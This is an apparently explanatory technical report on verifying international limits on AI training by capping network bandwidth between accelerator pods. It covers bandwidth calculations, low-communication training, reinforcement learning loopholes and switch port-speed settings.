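# Limiting AI clusters through network settings: port speeds, segmentation and traffic shaping

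## What network limits are meant to do in an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of computers that work together to train or run artificial intelligence models. A network connects the servers, called nodes. Each node holds several accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Training creates or changes a model, while inference runs a finished model to answer users. The same accelerators do both jobs, which makes it difficult for a regulator or treaty body to restrict the training of large models without shutting down services that people use every day.

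One proposal is to limit the cluster's internal network. This leaves the accelerators unchanged but caps the rate at which groups of them can exchange data, so that the cluster can easily answer users but is far too slow for a large training run. The cheapest version is the configuration limit, a restriction that exists only as a setting in a switch, network card or similar device. It costs almost nothing to install, but most of the problems with it arise because an administrator can remove it in minutes.

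### Why training fills the network and inference does not

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes a batch of text, and the software computes a gradient for each parameter, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. One group of accelerators would take far too long to process all the text a large model needs, so developers load identical copies of the model onto many groups and give each copy different text. The copies then produce different gradients, and they have to average these before changing any parameters, or they would become different models.

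This arrangement is known as data parallelism. According to *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the copies exchange gradients once per parameter update, though a copy may first work through several smaller batches and add up their gradients. The exchange uses an operation called all-reduce, which leaves every participant with the same average. If the gradients take up M bytes, which is roughly the size of the whole model, and there are p participants, each sends on average 2(p − 1)/p × M bytes. This approaches 2M as p grows. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each copy has to send and receive at least 810 GB for every batch, and a batch takes only seconds.

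Copies of a model that only answer users have nothing to average with one another. Each copy receives a question as tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns its answer the same way. A token can be sent as its number in the model's vocabulary, which takes 17 bits for Llama's 128,000 entries. Neither the question nor the answer depends on any other copy, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) point out in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, so an operator can cut the copies off from one another while each keeps answering users. The two researchers measured traffic between two nodes with two GPUs each. Training averaged about 1 GB/s and inference about 10 kB/s, with brief peaks as requests arrived. The ratio of 100,000 is best read as an illustration, because four GPUs on plain Ethernet are very different from a production cluster.

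A single copy of Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per parameter, does not fit in the memory of a server with eight H100 GPUs, so it has to be split across several accelerators. Under tensor parallelism, the accelerators split each layer and exchange intermediate results many times for every token. Under pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. Inference needs these exchanges as much as training does, so slowing every link in the cluster would severely slow both.

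A pod is a group of accelerators with fast links to each other and only a slow link to everything else. Its uplink is the link, or set of links, that connects it to anything outside the pod. A pod should be large enough to run one copy of a model efficiently and not much larger. Scher and Thiergart suggest 128 accelerators. They note that about ten could hold some of the best models of 2024, but that larger groups serve users more efficiently.

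A developer could try to avoid averaging gradients between pods by splitting one very large model across them. The pods would then have to send each other the intermediate results for each token. For Llama, these are 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, about 15,000 times the 17 bits of the token itself. The uplink would still be too slow, although by a smaller margin than with gradients.

The contrast is sharpest for pre-training, the long first phase in which developers adjust all of a model's parameters on a mass of text. Reinforcement learning, which now follows it, uses the network differently. The model generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and computing gradients is a smaller share of the work. Other training methods adjust only a small fraction of the parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether network limits would stop reinforcement learning or these methods.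 Scher and Thiergart raise a related concern, that more of the computation for training might shift to generating synthetic text to train on, which a pod can do behind a slow uplink. Low-communication training, in which groups of accelerators exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, more directly challenges the premise that training needs a fast network, and any numerical limit has to allow for it.

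### The networks a pod boundary has to cut

A modern AI data center has several networks. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a cluster that Meta built with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. A scale-up network uses very fast links to join accelerators within a server or rack. Meta's cluster uses NVIDIA's version, NVLink, to connect 72 GPUs across two adjacent racks. The scale-out network joins the racks through three levels of switches at 800 Gb/s per GPU. A separate front-end network provides general connectivity at 200 Gb/s per GPU.

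The scale-out network runs on Ethernet or on InfiniBand, a rival technology from supercomputing. Either way, it uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards move data between machines' memories without going through the operating system. According to *Switching Efficiency* (2026), a paper on data center design, the scale-up network carries the heavy local traffic of tensor parallelism, and the scale-out network carries the lighter remote traffic of data and pipeline parallelism.

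Storage traffic often has its own path. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard NVIDIA Hopper cluster in which each of a node's eight GPUs has a 400 Gb/s card for the scale-out network, and the node has one more card, of up to 400 Gb/s, for storage. Management networks carry administrators' logins, measurements and commands to start or stop machines. Some of that traffic usually travels out of band, over ports that work even when the server's operating system is down.

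| Network | What it carries | Example speed | At the pod boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Exchanges within one copy of a model | 4,800 Gb/s (600 GB/s) per A100 GPU, a 2020 design | Stays fast, unless it reaches beyond the pod |
| Scale-out | Gradients and intermediate results between nodes | 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) per GPU in Meta's cluster | Cut or slowed between pods |
| Storage | Training data, saved models | Up to 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) per Hopper node | Slowed, with an exception for loading models |
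| Front-end | Users' questions and answers, general connections | 200 Gb/s (25 GB/s) per GPU in Meta's cluster | Slowed; the natural uplink |
| Management | Logins, measurements, power control | Commonly 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) per port | Slowed or closely restricted |

A network limit has to cover every path out of a pod of GPUs, including slow links that nobody would choose for training. Cutting only the scale-out network, which developers built for gradients, achieves little. In a cluster like Meta's, the front-end links of a 72-GPU pod would still carry a combined 1,800 GB/s at full rate, enough to move a full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B in about half a second. Even a 1 Gb/s management port passes 125 MB/s, more than a hundred times the limits of around 1 MB/s or less that recent proposals favor.

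Storage traffic is hard to limit because inference also depends on it. An operator has to load hundreds of gigabytes into the pod before serving a model. Scher and Thiergart would allow a full-speed burst for this at intervals, for instance once every 48 hours. *DualPath* describes a harder problem in systems that serve long, many-step tasks. These systems store the model's intermediate results for earlier text, and reading them back can become the bottleneck of the whole service. The claim that inference needs hardly any bandwidth between pods therefore assumes that this storage is inside the pod or that the operator does without it.

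The networks are also not always physically separate. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster whose builders physically separated the training and storage networks. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of a 2026 reference design, the compute network is InfiniBand with its own ports, while storage and management are segments of an Ethernet network. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, warns that there is no single standard layout and that storage and management traffic share switches in some installations. In those installations, the separation between two networks may be only a configuration setting.

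### Where the settings sit

A switch is a box with many ports that forwards each incoming packet of data to the port leading toward its destination. A specialized chip forwards the packets at full speed. A small computer beside the chip runs the switch's operating system, which administrators use to set the speed of a port, the groups of ports that can reach each other, or how fast certain traffic may flow.

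A network interface card, or NIC, connects a server to a network. NVIDIA's current ConnectX-9 runs at up to 800 Gb/s, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*. A NIC's driver is part of the server's software, so whoever administers the server can normally change the card's settings. A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processor and operating system. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 handles traffic shaping (delaying packets to keep to a set rate) and telemetry (measurements a device sends out about itself) on the card instead of the server's main processors. DPUs are interesting for network limits because the people who run the server need not have the DPU's password.

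Most switches keep two sets of settings. The running configuration, in working memory, controls current traffic. The switch loads the saved configuration from permanent storage when it next starts. On many models, a command changes the running configuration immediately, but the saved one stays the same until the administrator saves the change. A port running slowly today may therefore return to 400 Gb/s after a restart, if that is the speed in the saved file. Even if the saved file contains the right limits, the switch may not be applying them now.

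NICs are less uniform in how they store settings. Some settings are stored in the card's permanent memory, and changes to them often take effect only after a restart. Others are set by the server's operating system and are lost at a restart unless a startup script reapplies them. A DPU stores its settings much as a small server would.

### From a rule about chips to a setting in a switch

The idea of limiting AI clusters through their networks comes from export control. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, tightened its rules on AI chips and asked the public for technical solutions that could exempt some chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave an example. A product might contain up to, say, 256 accelerators connected by fast links, with communication outside the set limited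 to 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using keys locked in tamperproof silicon. Buyers could then train small and medium models on the product, but could not easily combine many such products to train a large one.

Three months later, the research organization RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), whose subtitle repeats the heading of that question nearly word for word. Later writers credit the paper with introducing the "fixed set", although BIS had already sketched the essentials. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed set as a pod of chips assembled by the manufacturer, which authorizes each chip to connect at high speed only with the others. A protected component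 checks for altered firmware or added chips, and the chips stop working if it finds either. The paper also describes an alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of chips that may connect, which only a trusted body such as a regulator could raise.

A limit built into the chip is hard to undo and does not affect accelerators already in data centers. Scher and Thiergart therefore moved the limit into the networking equipment around the chip. Their main design gives each pod a device with a physical switch that has two positions, very slow and normal speed. Inspectors and security cameras confirm the switch's position. The auditor needs access to the building but sees no code, data or model parameters. Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart judged that developers could have it ready in under two years, and said that plugging and unplugging cables would work in the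 meantime.

The configuration limit needs no new equipment, because switches, NICs and DPUs already have settings that can slow or block traffic. O'Gara and colleagues thought existing management software might be the easiest route for a friendly operator, but doubted that it would resist tampering by an unfriendly one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple software monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks to engineer, with no capital expense. They also acknowledge that the results are trivial to fake, because in their prototype the operator's own machines do all the measuring and reporting.

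### Who has to convince whom

Two parties appear throughout this literature. The operator, which many papers call the prover, owns and runs the cluster and must show compliance. The auditor, or verifier, is the outside party that checks compliance, and may be an inspector, a national regulator or a treaty body. In the protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, the auditor sets the permitted rate and supplies the monitoring software. The operator installs the software and attests that it covers every link between nodes.

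The value of network limits depends on what the operator would do to cheat. One use is voluntary or domestic assurance. A company might announce that part of its capacity serves users only and publish its traffic figures, and a regulator might later require what the company had been doing by choice. Such a company is subject to contracts and the law, and its employees might talk. It may still cut corners, but it would risk a good deal by attempting an elaborate deception over a switch setting, so a cheap check that catches carelessness and casual cheating is useful.

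Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement on AI development. They assume opponents with a state's resources who would cheat in secret if they could. Cankaya assumes that the operator also distrusts the auditor and wants to protect its confidential data, which favors a method that needs only traffic volumes and settings. But the audited government's own staff would administer the devices from which the auditor reads those settings, and that government could order them to make the devices show whatever the treaty requires.

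## How low the bandwidth limit must be

A bandwidth limit has to be high enough for a pod to serve its users but far too low for it to train a large model jointly with other pods. Scher and Thiergart estimated both requirements for Llama 3.1 405B and suggested a cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) per pod. Other proposals allow each accelerator up to four thousand times as much. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about low-communication training, and some from how many accelerators share one cap.

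### A calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 accelerators because Meta did most of the model's pre-training in groups of 128 H100 GPUs, with one copy of the model per group. Each batch took about 6.2 seconds. They assume that a central server averages the gradients, which requires less bandwidth per pod than the usual all-reduce. Moving the 810 GB of gradients (812 GB in their paper) in each direction every 6.2 seconds requires about 131 GB/s, or roughly 1,050 Gb/s.

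The inference estimate starts from Meta's measurements of 16 GPUs, which processed about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. At the same speed per GPU, a pod of 128 would process 40,000. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 KB/s (680 kb/s) of incoming traffic. The 16 GPUs wrote answers at about 1,000 tokens per second, so the pod's outgoing traffic would be only 17 KB/s. Gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the incoming traffic.

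Low-communication training narrows this gap. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for many "inner steps" without contacting the others, then sends the total change in its parameters. Exchanging once every 100 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. A developer can also compress the update by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones. Scher and Thiergart found experiments with 125 to 500 inner steps on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, and another that compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning. They allowed a factor of 100 for each technique and multiplied the two, which they admit is imprecise. With this 10,000-fold allowance, a pod would exchange 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s (105 Mb/s).

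The cap is meant to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. A hundredth of 13.1 MB/s is close to 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). At that rate, an exchange of 8.1 GB takes 18 hours, while the computation between exchanges takes about ten minutes. The cap leaves only a thin margin for inference, at 1.5 times the bandwidth it needs. The inference estimate is also less certain than the training estimate, because larger groups of GPUs usually process more tokens per GPU than a group of 16 does, and there is little public data on how much more.

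Scher and Thiergart also calculated how fast a developer could train one enormous model split across pods. In their example, an operator claims that 128 pods are serving users, but each pod actually holds one slice of a model 128 times deeper than Llama. The researchers assume that each token's intermediate results consist of only 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, which favors the cheater. That makes 80,000 bits per token, so a 1 Mb/s uplink carries 12.5 tokens per second, while Llama's training processed about 2.6 million per second. Compressing the numbers 100-fold would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

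### An experiment on four GPUs

In tests published in July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two nodes in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by one 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link. The nodes had no NVLink, so even traffic inside a node ran about 20 times slower than in a well-equipped training server. A small program on each node read the traffic counters, and a central database collected the readings every 15 seconds.

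For training, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers are divided into parts called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. Traffic between the nodes averaged 2 to 3 GB/s (16 to 24 Gb/s) in both runs. That is more than plain gradient averaging would produce, because the software also split each model's parameters across the two nodes and had to gather them again at every step.

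The inference traffic of around 10 KB/s (80 kb/s) came from Llama 2 70B answering text questions. An image generator that received one request every two seconds peaked at about 700 KB/s (5.6 Mb/s). Traffic was lower for five-second videos than for images because the videos took so long to compute that the bursts came further apart. Loading a model onto the GPUs caused a brief spike well above everything else.

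The two researchers then simulated cheating by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama with DiLoCo, exchanging updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, but each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s (1.2 to 1.6 Gb/s) that was easy to distinguish from inference traffic.

From these graphs they chose two alarm thresholds, a rate of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) and a total of 2 GB in any hour. The hourly total averages 0.56 MB/s (4.4 Mb/s), so it is the stricter limit over long periods. Because sampling is slow, the rate alarm can miss a burst that falls between two readings, but the burst still counts toward the hourly total. If 1 MB/s were a hard cap instead of an alarm, slow sampling would not matter, and sending a 16 GB update for the 8-billion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours.

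The experiment shows that ordinary training and ordinary inference are easy to tell apart by traffic volume. It is much weaker evidence that an operator could not disguise training, because the DiLoCo run sent its updates uncompressed and all at once, and published methods can shrink updates and spread them over time. The experiment also did not measure how much traffic inference causes when a model is spread over several nodes. Llama 2 70B ran on a single node, so only questions and answers needed to cross the link.

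Sarbakysh and Moskvin list most of these weaknesses themselves. Their models were small and used few forms of parallelism. They left out common ways of speeding up inference, as well as other uses of accelerators, such as research experiments and non-AI work like weather simulation. Their monitoring program covered the main network card and the connections inside the node, but no management network. They chose the thresholds largely by eye.

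Their result for images also depends on scale. They conclude that image and video services fit under the limit, which is true for two GPUs sending 700 KB/s. At the same rate per GPU, 72 GPUs would send about 25 MB/s (200 Mb/s), nearly twice what Scher and Thiergart thought low-communication training would need. Stronger image compression would reduce this traffic. Another option, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to keep most pods text-only and put the pods that make images under additional oversight.

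### Why the proposed caps are so far apart

The proposed caps apply to groups of very different sizes, from a node with two accelerators to the 256 accelerators in BIS's example. Lucid Computing, a company that works on verifying the use of AI chips, has used 1 Gb/s for a pod of 72 accelerators. Another suggested cap is 100 KB/s for a rack with the computing power of about 100 H100s.

Dividing each bandwidth cap by the number of accelerators behind it makes the caps comparable. A pod with twice as many accelerators finishes the same training work in half the time, and needs twice the bandwidth to sustain that pace. It can also serve about twice as many users.

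| Proposal | Cap | Accelerators sharing it | Cap per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's example | 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) | 256 | 31,000 kb/s |
| Lucid Computing | 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | 72 | 14,000 kb/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, as tested | 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) | 2 | 4,000 kb/s |
| The same cap on a 72-GPU rack | 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) | 72 | 110 kb/s |
| Estimate from Google's traffic | 100 KB/s (0.8 Mb/s) | about 100 | 8 kb/s |
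| Scher and Thiergart | 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | 128 | 7.8 kb/s |

The two highest caps would stop ordinary data parallelism. At 1 GB/s, exchanging Llama's gradients takes 13 and a half minutes after every 6.2-second batch, and at 1 Gb/s it takes almost two hours. Neither cap would do much against low-communication training, which Scher and Thiergart estimated needs 13.1 MB/s. BIS published its example a month before the first paper on DiLoCo, a low-communication training method.

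Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap appears twice because they set it per node, and their nodes had only two GPUs. The same 1 MB/s shared by a rack of 72 GPUs is 36 times stricter per GPU. A rule that sets a cap without saying how many accelerators may share it therefore leaves out the most important number.

The limit of 100 KB/s per rack is based on inference rather than training, and its derivation contains a misprint. It puts the traffic into each rack at 12 billion tokens per second, which at 17 bits per token would be about 25 GB/s. A 100 KB/s cap would then shut the service down. The estimate's inputs give a far smaller figure. Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month on the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s, which would fill 30,000 such racks. Each rack would therefore handle 16 billion tokens a month, or about 6,200 per second. That is 13 KB/s at 17 bits per token, or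 25 KB/s as plain text at about four characters per token. The cap is four to eight times this average, so the misprint doesn't change the conclusion. However, the average covers all of Google's chips, including those that were training models or idle, so a rack that only serves users would need more.

The bandwidth needed for inference depends on the hardware and the model. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, recent hardware can run DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, at up to about 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. At that rate and two bytes per token, a rack of 72 GPUs would need 1.4 MB/s (11.5 Mb/s), which is more than their own threshold and over eleven times Scher and Thiergart's cap. The traffic per GPU is 30 times what Scher and Thiergart assumed for inference in 2024, because newer GPUs are faster and DeepSeek-R1 uses only a small part of its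 parameters for each token.

The gap between training and inference is therefore narrower. If we guess that each step takes ten seconds, DeepSeek-R1's gradients would need 134 GB/s in each direction. Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold allowance reduces this to 13.4 MB/s, which is only nine times the traffic of a rack serving users at full speed, compared with about 150 times in their Llama example.

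### How far low-communication training has come

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run with published bandwidth figures. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They computed for 20 minutes, or 30 inner steps, and then exchanged updates compressed 146-fold. With download speeds of 500 Mb/s and upload speeds of 110 Mb/s, an exchange took about 70 seconds, and the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time computing. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run with a model one-seventh the size, needed over eight minutes per exchange.

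The resulting model is respectable by 2023 standards. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens. Bandwidth of 110 Mb/s for eight GPUs is about 14 Mb/s per GPU. Lucid Computing's cap is about the same, so it would not have hindered this run.

Other recent runs used more bandwidth, or trained for only a short time:

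- Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s.
- Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a model with 100 billion parameters that the company Macrocosmos split over 48 separate A100 GPUs in mid-2026, with median speeds of 856 Mb/s for uploads and 1,322 Mb/s for downloads. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so the run shows that the system works, and very little about the quality of a finished model.
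- 0G, a company that builds decentralized AI infrastructure, promotes a method called DiLoCoX for models of 107 billion parameters, but presents it as a framework and has no finished model to show for it.

Simulations of Google's method suggest roughly how low the limit might have to be. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps needs 198 Gb/s between two data centers to keep the chips busy 95% of the time under ordinary data parallelism. With low-communication training and compressed updates, it needs 0.84 Gb/s. If a step takes five seconds and the chips may stand idle half the time, 50 Mb/s is enough.

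The allowance that Scher and Thiergart made in 2024 has held up well against these results. Covenant-72B exchanged updates 30 times less often than ordinary training and compressed them about 73-fold relative to 16-bit gradients, the baseline in their calculation. Together these cut communication about 2,200-fold, against the 10,000-fold they allowed. Small experiments have achieved larger reductions than Covenant-72B with each technique separately. Cruz reports 64-fold compression of the numbers passed between slices of a model, which is also within the 100-fold that Scher and Thiergart allowed for that case.

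The Covenant run also offers a test of the caps. According to Lidin and colleagues, participants sent one value in 64 and used 14 bits for each, so an update came to about 2 GB. (Sending that at 110 Mb/s would take almost two and a half minutes, twice the time they report, so the published figures agree only roughly.) A pod of 128 H100s would do a participant's 20 minutes of work in about three minutes. Under a cap of 1 Mb/s, it would then need four and a half hours to send the update, making the run roughly 95 times slower, which is very near the slowdown Scher and Thiergart were aiming for.

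A cap slows training less on a rack of 72 newer GPUs. If the cap is just high enough for the rack to serve DeepSeek-R1 at full speed, about 12 Mb/s, each update takes 22 minutes to send and the work between updates takes a little over two minutes. Training would be only about ten times slower, which agrees with the ninefold gap in the previous calculation, although the two estimates start from different models. Receiving the other pods' updates would add some delay. Compressing the users' text would allow a lower cap, and many services run well below full speed. Still, an auditor who does not want to slow down a busy modern text service should expect a cap to make a cheater's training about ten times slower, not the hundred times that the literature usually mentions.

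Whether a factor of ten is enough depends on the cheater. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who trains on many small sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s. The target was 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training size), about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B took. The hardware costs $13 million with 1 Gb/s per site, $31 million with 100 Mb/s, $119 million with 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion with 10 Mb/s. Between 30 and 10 Mb/s, the developer has to stop keeping a whole copy of the model at each site, and the number of sites rises from 168 to over 3,000.

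Even the slowest of these connections is 80 times faster per accelerator than Scher and Thiergart's cap, so the simulation supports the idea that very low caps are expensive to work around. The exact amounts are unreliable because Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies.

Rahman nevertheless considers bandwidth caps a weak countermeasure, because this developer hides the sites from the regulator and buys ordinary internet access, which no government could restrict to such low rates. A declared cluster is different because the auditor knows where the accelerators are and the cap applies to the links between them. But slowing down declared accelerators achieves less if a government cannot keep track of its accelerators.

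Low-communication training also becomes less efficient as the number of pods grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one copy of the model to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, and extrapolates to a sixfold loss at 10,000 copies. The largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing power behind the biggest models of 2025. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the biggest models, and at those rates would catch up in five and a half years. They have stayed small mostly for lack of money and access to hardware. A state with a large cluster has both, so the size of past runs is poor evidence of what a government could do under a bandwidth cap.

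### How large a pod can be

The limit has two parts, the bandwidth cap and the size of the pod. The pod has to hold everything that one copy of the model needs, which can be a lot.

The intermediate results that a model stores for earlier text, called the key-value (KV) cache, are far larger than the text itself. Covenant-72B has a fairly standard design, with 80 layers that each store 2,048 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, this is about 330 KB per token, while the token itself takes two or three bytes. The cache for a 1,000-token prompt is 330 MB, which would take 44 minutes to cross a 1 Mb/s uplink. Some services read prompts on one set of machines and write the answers on another. Both sets would have to be in the same pod, because the cache has to move between them.

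Mixture-of-experts models cause a similar problem. When the experts are on different nodes, the intermediate results for each token must travel to the right expert and back, in layer after layer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that one copy of a large model, in training or in use, can occupy dozens or the low hundreds of accelerators. An auditor who insists on pods of eight or sixteen accelerators would make such models impractical to serve. That might be welcome for some purposes. Scher and Thiergart point out that very small pods could limit the use of especially large models as well as their training.

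Pods should be kept small because a pod can also train a model by itself, and no cap on the uplink affects that. At 40% of its theoretical speed, a plausible figure for training, a pod of 128 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. One rack of 72 GB200s performs about 2 × 10^24. Both exceed 10^24 FLOP, the size at which one proposed international agreement would ban pre-training. However, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken a single H100 pod about 24 years.

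Manufacturers' own pods can be much larger. Rahman lists a Google pod with 8,960 TPU v5p accelerators. At the same 40% utilization, it would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than Llama 3.1 405B required. A rule that accepted the manufacturer's definition of a pod would therefore permit large training runs inside a single pod. It would be more sensible to limit each pod's computing power, and that limit would have to fall over time. Rahman cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, so a pod that is harmless today may not be in two or three years.

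The largest models need pods of a hundred accelerators or more, but as accelerators get faster, more training fits inside one pod. The auditor cannot resolve this conflict with any bandwidth limit.

### Reinforcement learning

These calculations all concern pre-training. Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict with network limits, because most of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. These attempts are text, and on the uplink they look the same as answers sent to users.

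INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect, shows how far developers can separate writing attempts from calculating updates. Epoch AI reports that the run coordinated more than 800 nodes over the internet to train a model with 32 billion parameters, and that the nodes writing attempts used four times as much computing power as those calculating updates. The nodes writing attempts can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the newest one. In a cluster with network limits, most of the accelerators could write attempts within their bandwidth caps, while one pod, or a facility outside the limits, calculated the updates.

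A cap does slow the delivery of the updated model to the pods. At two bytes per parameter, a model of this size takes up 64 GB, and sending it into a pod at 1 Mb/s takes six days, though compression would shorten that. The larger weakness is the exception for loading models. If a pod may receive data at full speed every 48 hours, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, it can load a new version each time. An undetected lapse in the cap would also let it do so.

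Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose sending new models through a server the auditor trusts, which would check that the operator may use them. They also observe that loading only requires traffic into the pod, so an exception for loading could leave the outgoing cap in place. This would prevent pods from exchanging gradients in both directions while the exception applies. It helps little against reinforcement learning, because the outgoing data is only text.

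How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so an agreement to prevent larger base models could tolerate some of it, but an agreement to stop models from becoming more capable could not. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in a very large future run to go to reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data, both of which are easier to spread out than pre-training.

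Catching this kind of training requires inspecting the content of the uplink traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe network taps, which record a pod's incoming and outgoing tokens so that a separate cluster can rerun a sample and check that the declared model produced the output. Tokens from a model the operator was secretly training would fail this check. But whoever runs the check must handle users' questions and a copy of the model, which the operator could keep private if the auditor measured only traffic volume.

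## Capped port speeds

The most direct configuration limit is to run a pod's boundary ports more slowly than their hardware allows. An administrator can do this with a command or two per port, and all traffic on the link then moves at the lower rate. But equipment built for AI clusters offers only a few speeds, and even the slowest are far above the caps in the literature.

### How a link gets its speed

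A fast link consists of several slower parallel channels called lanes. A port's speed is the number of lanes multiplied by the speed of each. According to NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual*, a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand port has four lanes of 100 Gb/s, and earlier generations used four lanes of 50 or 25 Gb/s.

A lane's speed depends on how often the signal changes and how many bits each change carries. Older equipment uses two signal levels to send one bit per change, while newer equipment uses four levels to send two. A port can therefore reach the same speed with different numbers of lanes. NVIDIA's *Switch Port Attributes*, from the manual for its Cumulus Linux switch software, gives the example of a 100 Gb/s port that can use either four lanes with two levels or two lanes with four.

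The two ends of a link have to run at the same speed. In auto-negotiation, each end advertises the speeds it supports, and the link normally uses the fastest one they share. An administrator can have the switch advertise only one speed, such as 10 Gb/s, so that the device at the other end has to use that speed or go without a link. The administrator can also turn auto-negotiation off and force a speed, but then the switch advertises nothing and someone has to set the other end to match.

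Fixed port speeds are common in AI clusters. AMD (2026), which makes AI accelerators, recommends turning off auto-negotiation on network cards and setting a single speed, because this prevents unexpected changes and makes performance problems easier to trace. A speed cap would use the same setting, with an unusually low value.

On InfiniBand, the administrator sets a list of permitted speeds. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Interface Commands* lists speeds from SDR (10 Gb/s on four lanes) to NDR (400 Gb/s). The switch normally adds SDR to the list automatically, but this doesn't weaken a cap because SDR is the slowest speed. A separate command restricts the port to one lane, on which SDR would give 2.5 Gb/s.

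Port speed can also be set from outside the switch. The HPC Advisory Council's *How to Change port speed for InfiniBand Unmanaged Switches* explains how to lower a port from 200 to 100 Gb/s with commands run on a server. The subnet manager, the program that configures an InfiniBand network, also has a setting for forcing speeds.

Changing a port's speed takes the link down until the two ends establish the connection again, and traffic typically resumes within seconds. If the administrator forces a new speed at only one end, the link may stay down. An operator who secretly raised a port's speed would therefore cause a short gap in traffic, and Cumulus Linux counts such interruptions for each port.

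### The lowest speed a port accepts

NVIDIA's hardware manual for its SN5000 switches lists speeds of 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gb/s for the main ports of the SN5600. The only setting below 10 Gb/s is to turn the port off. Juniper's *QFX5140 Ports and Interfaces* and *AMD Configuration* show similar or higher minimums for current devices from other manufacturers.

| Device | Full speed of an Ethernet port | Lowest speed without splitting the port |
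|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SN4700, an older switch | 400 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA SN5400 switch | 400 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA SN5600 switch | 800 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
| Juniper QFX5140 switch | 800 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Broadcom Thor2 network card | 400 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-8 network card | 400 Gb/s | 25 Gb/s |

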